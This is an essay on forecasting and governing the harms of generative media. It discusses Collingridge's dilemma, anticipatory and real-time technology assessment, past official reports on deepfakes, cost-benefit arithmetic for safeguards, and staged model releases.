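A bank that identifies telephone customers only by their voices has to forecast when voice cloning will become good enough to fool its system. If the date it predicts is a year too late, criminals can empty accounts while the bank designs a replacement. A bank that already offers confirmation through its app can switch off the voice check in an afternoon, so it would lose much less money from the same forecasting error.

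Collingridge had other remedies that receive less attention, according to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Several of them apply directly to generative media:

- Keep several options open. A newspaper that can check a video's origin, analyse the file and telephone a witness does not depend on any one of these methods.
- Choose systems that still work when the forecast is wrong. An employee who calls the boss back on a known number is safer whether convincing voice clones arrive this year or in five years.
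- Limit entrenchment. A developer can remove a risky feature more easily before other companies have built products on it.
- Avoid relying on a few very large units. If every bank bought the same identity check, one new forgery method could defeat them all.
- Reduce the dogmatism of experts, who may otherwise defend a failing system for too long.

Flexibility usually costs money. The bank has to maintain two identity checks, and a developer that keeps a model on its own servers has to pay for the computing. The method also depends on people discovering mistakes, which is a weakness for sexual deepfakes because a victim may never learn that they exist.

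Some large mistakes are avoidable even when nobody can describe the coming product. Genus and Stirling point out that experience with similar decisions can help. In 2019, nobody could have described the image editor that X would offer in 2025, but DeepNude had already shown what some people would do with a program that undressed women in photographs.

### Bringing assessment into the laboratory

Early technology assessors mostly wrote expert reports for legislators. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Such reports can arrive too late, after a developer has made the main design choices.

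Constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, tries to influence those choices. Assessors bring designers together with future users and critics while the product can still change. For a video generator, they might invite victims of sexual deepfakes and teachers to comment before the developer decides whether users can upload photographs of other people. The victims and teachers could point out abuses that the developer's own staff tend to miss in trials.

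In 2002, David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, which assesses a technology while research on it is still under way. It combines studies of comparable technologies, maps of current research, tracking of public attitudes, and discussion of the available choices. In practice, it mainly adds repeated testing. A single report soon becomes outdated, but an assessor who repeats the same test on viewers with each major video model can revise the advice every few months.

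Guston and others later developed anticipatory governance, largely through work on nanotechnology. It aims to build the ability to explore possible futures, involve the public, and bring social scientists into laboratories. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) explain in *Anticipating impacts* that the approach compares plausible futures without predicting which will happen. The work should begin when people know enough about a technology to discuss it sensibly but its effects are still uncertain. For generated video, September 2022 would have been a reasonable time, because Meta had just described Make-A-Video.

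In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) criticise computer scientists for listing possible harms without doing much to prevent them. They propose four stages: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. During planning, a team decides whom to involve, which harms to consider and how it will respond to what it finds. If the team cannot reduce a risk enough, it should consider stopping development or not releasing the system.

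Katzman and colleagues would not judge the process by the accuracy of its forecasts, because a team that foresees a harm and prevents it makes its own forecast wrong. This is sensible, but it also lets careless alarmists excuse every failed warning. So separate forecasts with and without precautions are useful here too.

Katzman and colleagues would also use these stages to settle legal disputes over whether a harm was "reasonably foreseeable". A regulator would examine how the developer looked for harms and what it did about them. For example, Seedance 2.0 produced a man's voice from his photograph. A regulator could ask whether ByteDance had tested for voices that users did not supply, which is easier to establish than whether it should have predicted this particular result.

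### Disputes over control, speculation and determinism

Genus and Stirling value Collingridge's work but find the idea of "control" as problematic as it is helpful. One difficulty is that it focuses attention on when an authority should restrict a technology rather than on who chose its direction. They complain that European innovation policy often starts with a technology that powerful interests already favour, then looks for problems it might solve. Policymakers could instead start with a problem and compare several ways of solving it.

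For synthetic speech, this would mean asking which uses require a copy of a real person's voice. Someone who is losing the ability to speak may want a copy of their own voice, but a navigation app works well with an invented one. A developer could therefore offer preset voices widely and restrict cloning to a few purposes, regardless of the fraud forecast.

Genus and Stirling also find that writers on responsible innovation tend to neglect accountability. The public may join a consultation while a company or ministry makes the important decisions elsewhere. A developer could help by publishing who approved a release, which forecast they relied on, and what evidence would have changed their minds. This would not remove the problem of timing, however, because even a direction the public has chosen democratically can turn out badly.

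The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 to a type of argument he found in the ethics of nanotechnology. It begins with an "if" about a possible technology and continues with a "then" about its consequences, which people go on to discuss as though the technology were on its way. For example, someone might argue that if deepfakes become undetectable, courts will have to stop trusting video, so they need new rules now. This argument leaves out how likely undetectable deepfakes are and when they might arrive.

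Nordmann also worried that remote possibilities would draw attention away from present problems. The 2019 debate about deepfakes gives this some support, because politicians concentrated on elections although most deepfakes were pornographic. But lawmakers could deal with both. California passed laws on election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes in the same month, and Virginia had already extended its law on sexual images to cover deepfakes.

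Seth Lazar discusses a related objection in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The objection is that people who try to anticipate the effects of AI often slip into technological determinism, the belief that a technology's properties alone decide what it will do to society. His example is the early warnings that the internet would inevitably trap people in "echo chambers", where they would hear only views like their own. The reality was much more complicated. People who forecast a deepfake election made a similar mistake when they inferred what voters would do from what a forger could make.

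Lazar proposes making conditional forecasts within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from existing AI and institutions. Within it, an assessor identifies features that make particular harms more likely, without predicting the overall outcome. In early 2024, for example, an assessor could have asked what fraudsters would do if video generators gained reliable speech, given how companies approved payments at the time. The answer would have been useful whether reliable speech arrived in one year or three.

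He considers this work especially worthwhile when progress is rapid, research can reach the public quickly, outcomes vary widely, and people have some means of influencing them. Generative media meet all four conditions, although people have less influence over outcomes once a developer has published a model's weights.

Lazar also credits early research on biased algorithms with reducing discrimination, because developers learned about the danger before using the algorithms widely. This is plausible, but as with the 2020 election, nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings. Lazar argues more convincingly that developers cannot avoid anticipating effects. Someone has to decide what a new generator will refuse to make, and that decision involves a forecast of how people will use it.

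### What the official assessments of deepfakes foresaw

In September 2019, the International Risk Governance Center in Switzerland held a workshop for experts in law, technology, policy, the media and business. Collins (2019) reports on the workshop in *Forged Authenticity* and lists 15 possible responses to deepfakes. He suggests ranking dangers by severity, scale and the target's ability to recover. On this basis, he gives priority to individuals, who may suffer severe and lasting harm, and to society as a whole, where trust might gradually erode. He expects many organisations to cope by adapting their existing defences against fraud.

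The priority for individuals has held up well. The judgement about organisations was reasonable for large ones, since Arup survived its fake video meeting, but a small company might not survive a much smaller loss. Collins also proposed a defence that would have been useful against such frauds, in which a finance director's device would confirm that a call came from the chief executive's device before either of them spoke. The quality of the imitation would then matter much less, so the company would not need to forecast it.

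The workshop report also called for police forces and insurers to record when a case involved a deepfake, and for a central body in each country to combine the figures. Such records would have made later forecasts of harm much easier to check. But American fraud totals still do not separate deepfakes from other methods. TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, describes research on the spread and effects of deepfakes as "still under-developed".

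In *Risk governance and the rise of deepfakes*, published in May 2021, Collins and Ebrahimi identified cloned voices as a potential "game-changer" that could cause confusion over telephone networks. They were right about the danger, but they thought voices were harder to fake than video. Cheap voice cloning was instead available by 2023, well before most people could make convincing video.

They were also sceptical of automatic detection. They noted that people uploaded 720,000 hours of video to YouTube every day, so even a detector that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would miss a huge number of deepfakes. False alarms would probably be the larger problem. If 1 per cent of those hours were deepfakes and the detector were equally accurate on real and fake footage, it would miss about 7 hours of deepfakes a day and wrongly flag about 713 hours of real video.

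The US Government Accountability Office, which examines policy questions for Congress, published a two-page briefing on deepfakes in February 2020. The office warned of risks to elections and public trust but recognised that people had mainly used deepfakes to make pornography without consent. It added that even perfect detection might not stop a false video from misleading people, because many viewers would never check it.

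The briefing was less helpful about who was at risk. It said that common programs generally needed hundreds or thousands of pictures of a face, which made celebrities and political leaders the most common targets. This described the software fairly, but Collins had already reported that researchers could animate a face from a handful of images. Within months, a single photograph was enough. Ordinary people reading the briefing could have concluded that they were not at risk.

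The office asked what policies might work but recommended none, so its work cannot be compared directly with later laws. Congress addressed one of the office's questions in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's valid request.

### A five-year forecast that has now come due

The most detailed of these assessments was *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), which the Dutch Rathenau Instituut led for STOA, the European Parliament's panel on the future of science and technology. The team reviewed research and laws, interviewed nine experts, and described how deepfakes might develop over the next five years.

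| Expectation in 2021 | What had happened by late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tools would become part of everyday social media | Millions of people had used generators built into social apps | Right |
| Abuse would spread well beyond celebrities | Private individuals, including children, had become frequent victims | Right |
| Forgers would need very little material | One photograph or 15 seconds of speech could be enough | Right |
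| Phones with 3D sensors would soon give forgers large amounts of facial data | Ordinary photographs and recordings proved sufficient | Little sign of it |
| Advanced forgers would still be able to evade detection | Some fakes passed, but detectors caught many others | Unclear |

The study predicted that the likelihood of malicious use would rise from low to "moderate to high". The direction was right, but without a number the forecast was little help to a bank or platform deciding how much to spend.

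The study's largest omission was the ability to create almost any scene from a written description. The team concentrated on face and voice manipulation and on two older methods, generative adversarial networks and autoencoders, which compress and rebuild faces. OpenAI had shown its first text-to-image generator, DALL·E, in January 2021, so there was already some evidence that the technology could develop in another direction. The study also defined deepfakes as only media showing people, which left out fabricated floods, explosions and empty battlefields.

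This omission weakened the recommendations less than it weakened the forecast, because many of the recommendations concerned what people did with a fake. For example, a victim needs a way to have an image removed regardless of how it was made. The next table compares some of the study's policy options with later EU law.

| Option in 2021 | Later EU action |
|---|---|
| Require toolmakers to build in labels | The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark generated media in a form that software can read |
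| Classify deepfake tools as high risk | The EU did not adopt this as a general rule |
| Ban some uses | Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban apps that create nude images of people without consent |
| Require platforms to label and remove deepfakes | The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires a way to report illegal content, and lists labels among the measures the largest platforms may need |
| Make platforms slow the spread of deepfakes | The EU did not adopt a general duty |

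These similarities do not show that the study caused the laws. The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act before the study appeared, and the scandal over Grok's sexualised images came only a few months before the agreement on nudity apps.

According to Euronews' *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?*, companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that ban, so it is too early to judge its effect. In this case, lawmakers were slow to act despite plenty of warning. DeepNude had appeared almost seven and a half years before the deadline, and the 2021 study had described a Telegram service that undressed women and girls in photographs.

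Assessment can also be slow. In 2022, TAB began what it called a brief study of deepfakes, and it finished in 2025. Stable Diffusion, Sora and Veo 3 appeared during those years. A parliament can reduce the problem by publishing short updates during a study, which would be in keeping with real-time technology assessment.

### What 119 people imagined about generated news

Experts tend to look for the harms they already know, so Kieslich and colleagues asked other people as well. In August and September 2023, they recruited 156 EU residents, split equally among news consumers, technology developers and people who write or produce content. Each participant wrote a short story of at least 1,000 characters about how generative AI might harm the news. The researchers removed 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that they suspected a chatbot had written, leaving 119.

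The groups noticed different dangers. News consumers wrote more about personal distress and damaged reputations, content creators about the quality of journalism, and developers about security. In one consumer's story, victims around the world pressured the makers of a photo-editing app, who then asked users for photo identification to ensure they altered only pictures of themselves. Two years later, OpenAI adopted a similar consent rule for Sora 2.

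A single good match among 119 stories is weak evidence that the method can predict. The method is useful for adding possibilities that a developer can test. The participants, who were mostly white and well educated, also had blind spots. None mentioned the environmental harm of AI, which experts often include.

Kieslich and colleagues also asked whether a legal duty to label AI content would have changed the stories. Of the about 110 people whose answers they counted, 43 expected it to be highly effective, 23 partly effective and 23 not effective. Content creators were the most sceptical. Some participants thought readers would stop noticing the labels, as smokers get used to warnings on cigarette packets, and others pointed out that a malicious forger would ignore the law.

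These reasons are more useful than the totals because a regulator can check each one. It can test whether readers still notice a label after seeing it every day for a month, and count how many harmful fakes carry one. If few do, the regulator will need other measures against forgers, even if labels help honest publishers.

### How likely a harm must be before a safeguard is worthwhile

Stories can show what might go wrong, but someone still has to decide whether to pay for protection. Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent half of a harm worth 20 units. If *p* is the probability of the harm, the safeguard is worth adopting when:

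p × 0.5 × 20 > 1

This is true whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. Now suppose that a delay leaves the safeguard able to prevent only a tenth of the harm. The condition becomes:

p × 0.1 × 20 > 1

The threshold rises to 50 per cent if action is delayed. Two forecasters who put the probability at 15 and 45 per cent should therefore both support early action and reject the delayed version unless they receive new evidence. An early decision can require a less precise forecast than a late one.

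Decision-makers can also wait and learn more. The table gives the expected total cost of several policies, including the safeguard and the remaining harm. It assumes the test is free and always right, and that a safeguard adopted after the test would still prevent 40 per cent of the harm.

| Policy | 5% chance of harm | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the safeguard | 1.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
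| Adopt it now | 1.50 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Adopt it only after the harm is obvious | 0.95 | 3.80 | 9.50 |
| Adopt it only if a test shows danger | 0.65 | 2.60 | 6.50 |

Waiting for the test is better than acting now if the chance of harm is below one in three. Above that, the protection lost during the delay outweighs the savings from avoiding unnecessary safeguards. Waiting for obvious harm makes sense only when the chance of harm is low and no good test exists.

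Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one misses a fifth of dangerous models and falsely flags a tenth of safe ones. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, the expected cost of waiting for the test rises from 2.60 to 2.96, almost the same as the cost of acting immediately. The test would not be worth waiting for if it were slightly less accurate or cost more than 0.04 units.

The sums also don't show who bears the costs and who benefits. A bank may pay for a new identity check and receive most of the benefit, but a developer that delays a video generator loses sales while other people avoid the harm. So the developer may reject a safeguard that would be worthwhile for society, even if everyone accepts the same forecast.

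### Releasing a model so that mistakes can be corrected

Developers can apply Collingridge's advice by releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Collins notes that OpenAI delayed the full version for months because it feared misuse. Between February and November, it published larger and larger versions while watching for abuse.

Suppose a developer first releases the model to a twentieth of its eventual users. If the model is dangerous, these users cause 1 unit of harm, and the developer then spends 1 unit on the safeguard, which prevents half of the remaining 19 units of harm. With a 20 per cent chance of danger, the expected cost is 2.30 units, compared with 3.00 for adopting the safeguard at the start.

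That advantage depends on early users behaving like later ones. If the trial revealed the danger only half the time, the expected loss would be 3.15. To be worthwhile, the trial must reveal it at least 59 per cent of the time. Artists and trusted testers are unlikely to expose the risk of harassment or fraud that often, so developers should also pay red teamers to imitate criminals and admit some ordinary users under close monitoring.

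Previews help people outside the company prepare. In the example, a preview gives a bank time to install its safeguard, which prevents half of the harm instead of a tenth. This saves 8 units if the danger is real, or 1.6 units on average if the chance of danger is 20 per cent. To prepare, recipients such as the bank need information like the results of an impersonation test and an expected release date, not just attractive sample clips.

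OpenAI gave ten months' notice of Sora, but competition makes it hard for developers to keep giving that much notice. A regulator could require every developer to give banks and platforms a few months' confidential notice of a specific capability, such as cloning a voice from a short recording. This would reduce the advantage developers gain by giving no warning. However, the rule would not bind developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and a leak could alert criminals.

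A developer can also keep a release correctable by offering access that it can withdraw. Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings 6 units of benefit, while offering the model only through the developer's website brings 4. If the model proves dangerous, publishing the weights leads to 20 units of harm, while the website leads to 5 before the developer shuts it down. The website is the better choice if the chance of danger exceeds about 13 per cent.

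Shutting down the website achieves much less if someone else has already published an equally good model. Withdrawal also comes too late for the first victims. X could stop Grok from making more sexualised pictures, but it could not remove every copy that people had saved.

Developers can prepare for such decisions by committing in advance to how they will respond to particular test results. For instance, a developer might promise to withhold voice cloning if more than 30 per cent of volunteers' relatives accept the clones as real. The developer needs to specify the test, the threshold and the response before it knows the results. Otherwise, a company that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

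A company can still change its own rules, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its tracked risks. A commitment is stronger if a regulator can enforce it or an outside body runs the test. It should have an expiry date, because a threshold that seems sensible today may become pointless once free tools have the same capability.

### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can gain new abilities quickly, while good evidence about their risks takes longer to collect. Policymakers who act before the evidence is conclusive may impose measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting may leave society unprepared.

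This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, with a different emphasis. Collingridge was mainly concerned that people would come to depend on a technology and find it expensive to change. Bengio and his colleagues were more concerned that a new capability could cause serious harm before anyone had measured the risk. Both concerns apply to generative media, because a new model can cause harm within days and the services built around it can still be difficult to change years later.

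The 2025 report describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Developers and governments can agree on measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, or governments can require evidence of safety before release. In the numerical example, a reliable test finished before release would preserve the safeguard's full effect. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, the expected cost would fall from 2.60 to 2.20, so delaying the release for the test would be worthwhile if the delay cost less than 0.40 units.

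The evidence dilemma applies more to some dangers than to others. Nobody has yet documented a bank run caused by a deepfake, so regulators have good reason to prefer cheap, reversible precautions. Evidence about sexual deepfakes has been plentiful since 2019, so lawmakers did not need to forecast the next video model before giving victims a quick way to have the images removed.
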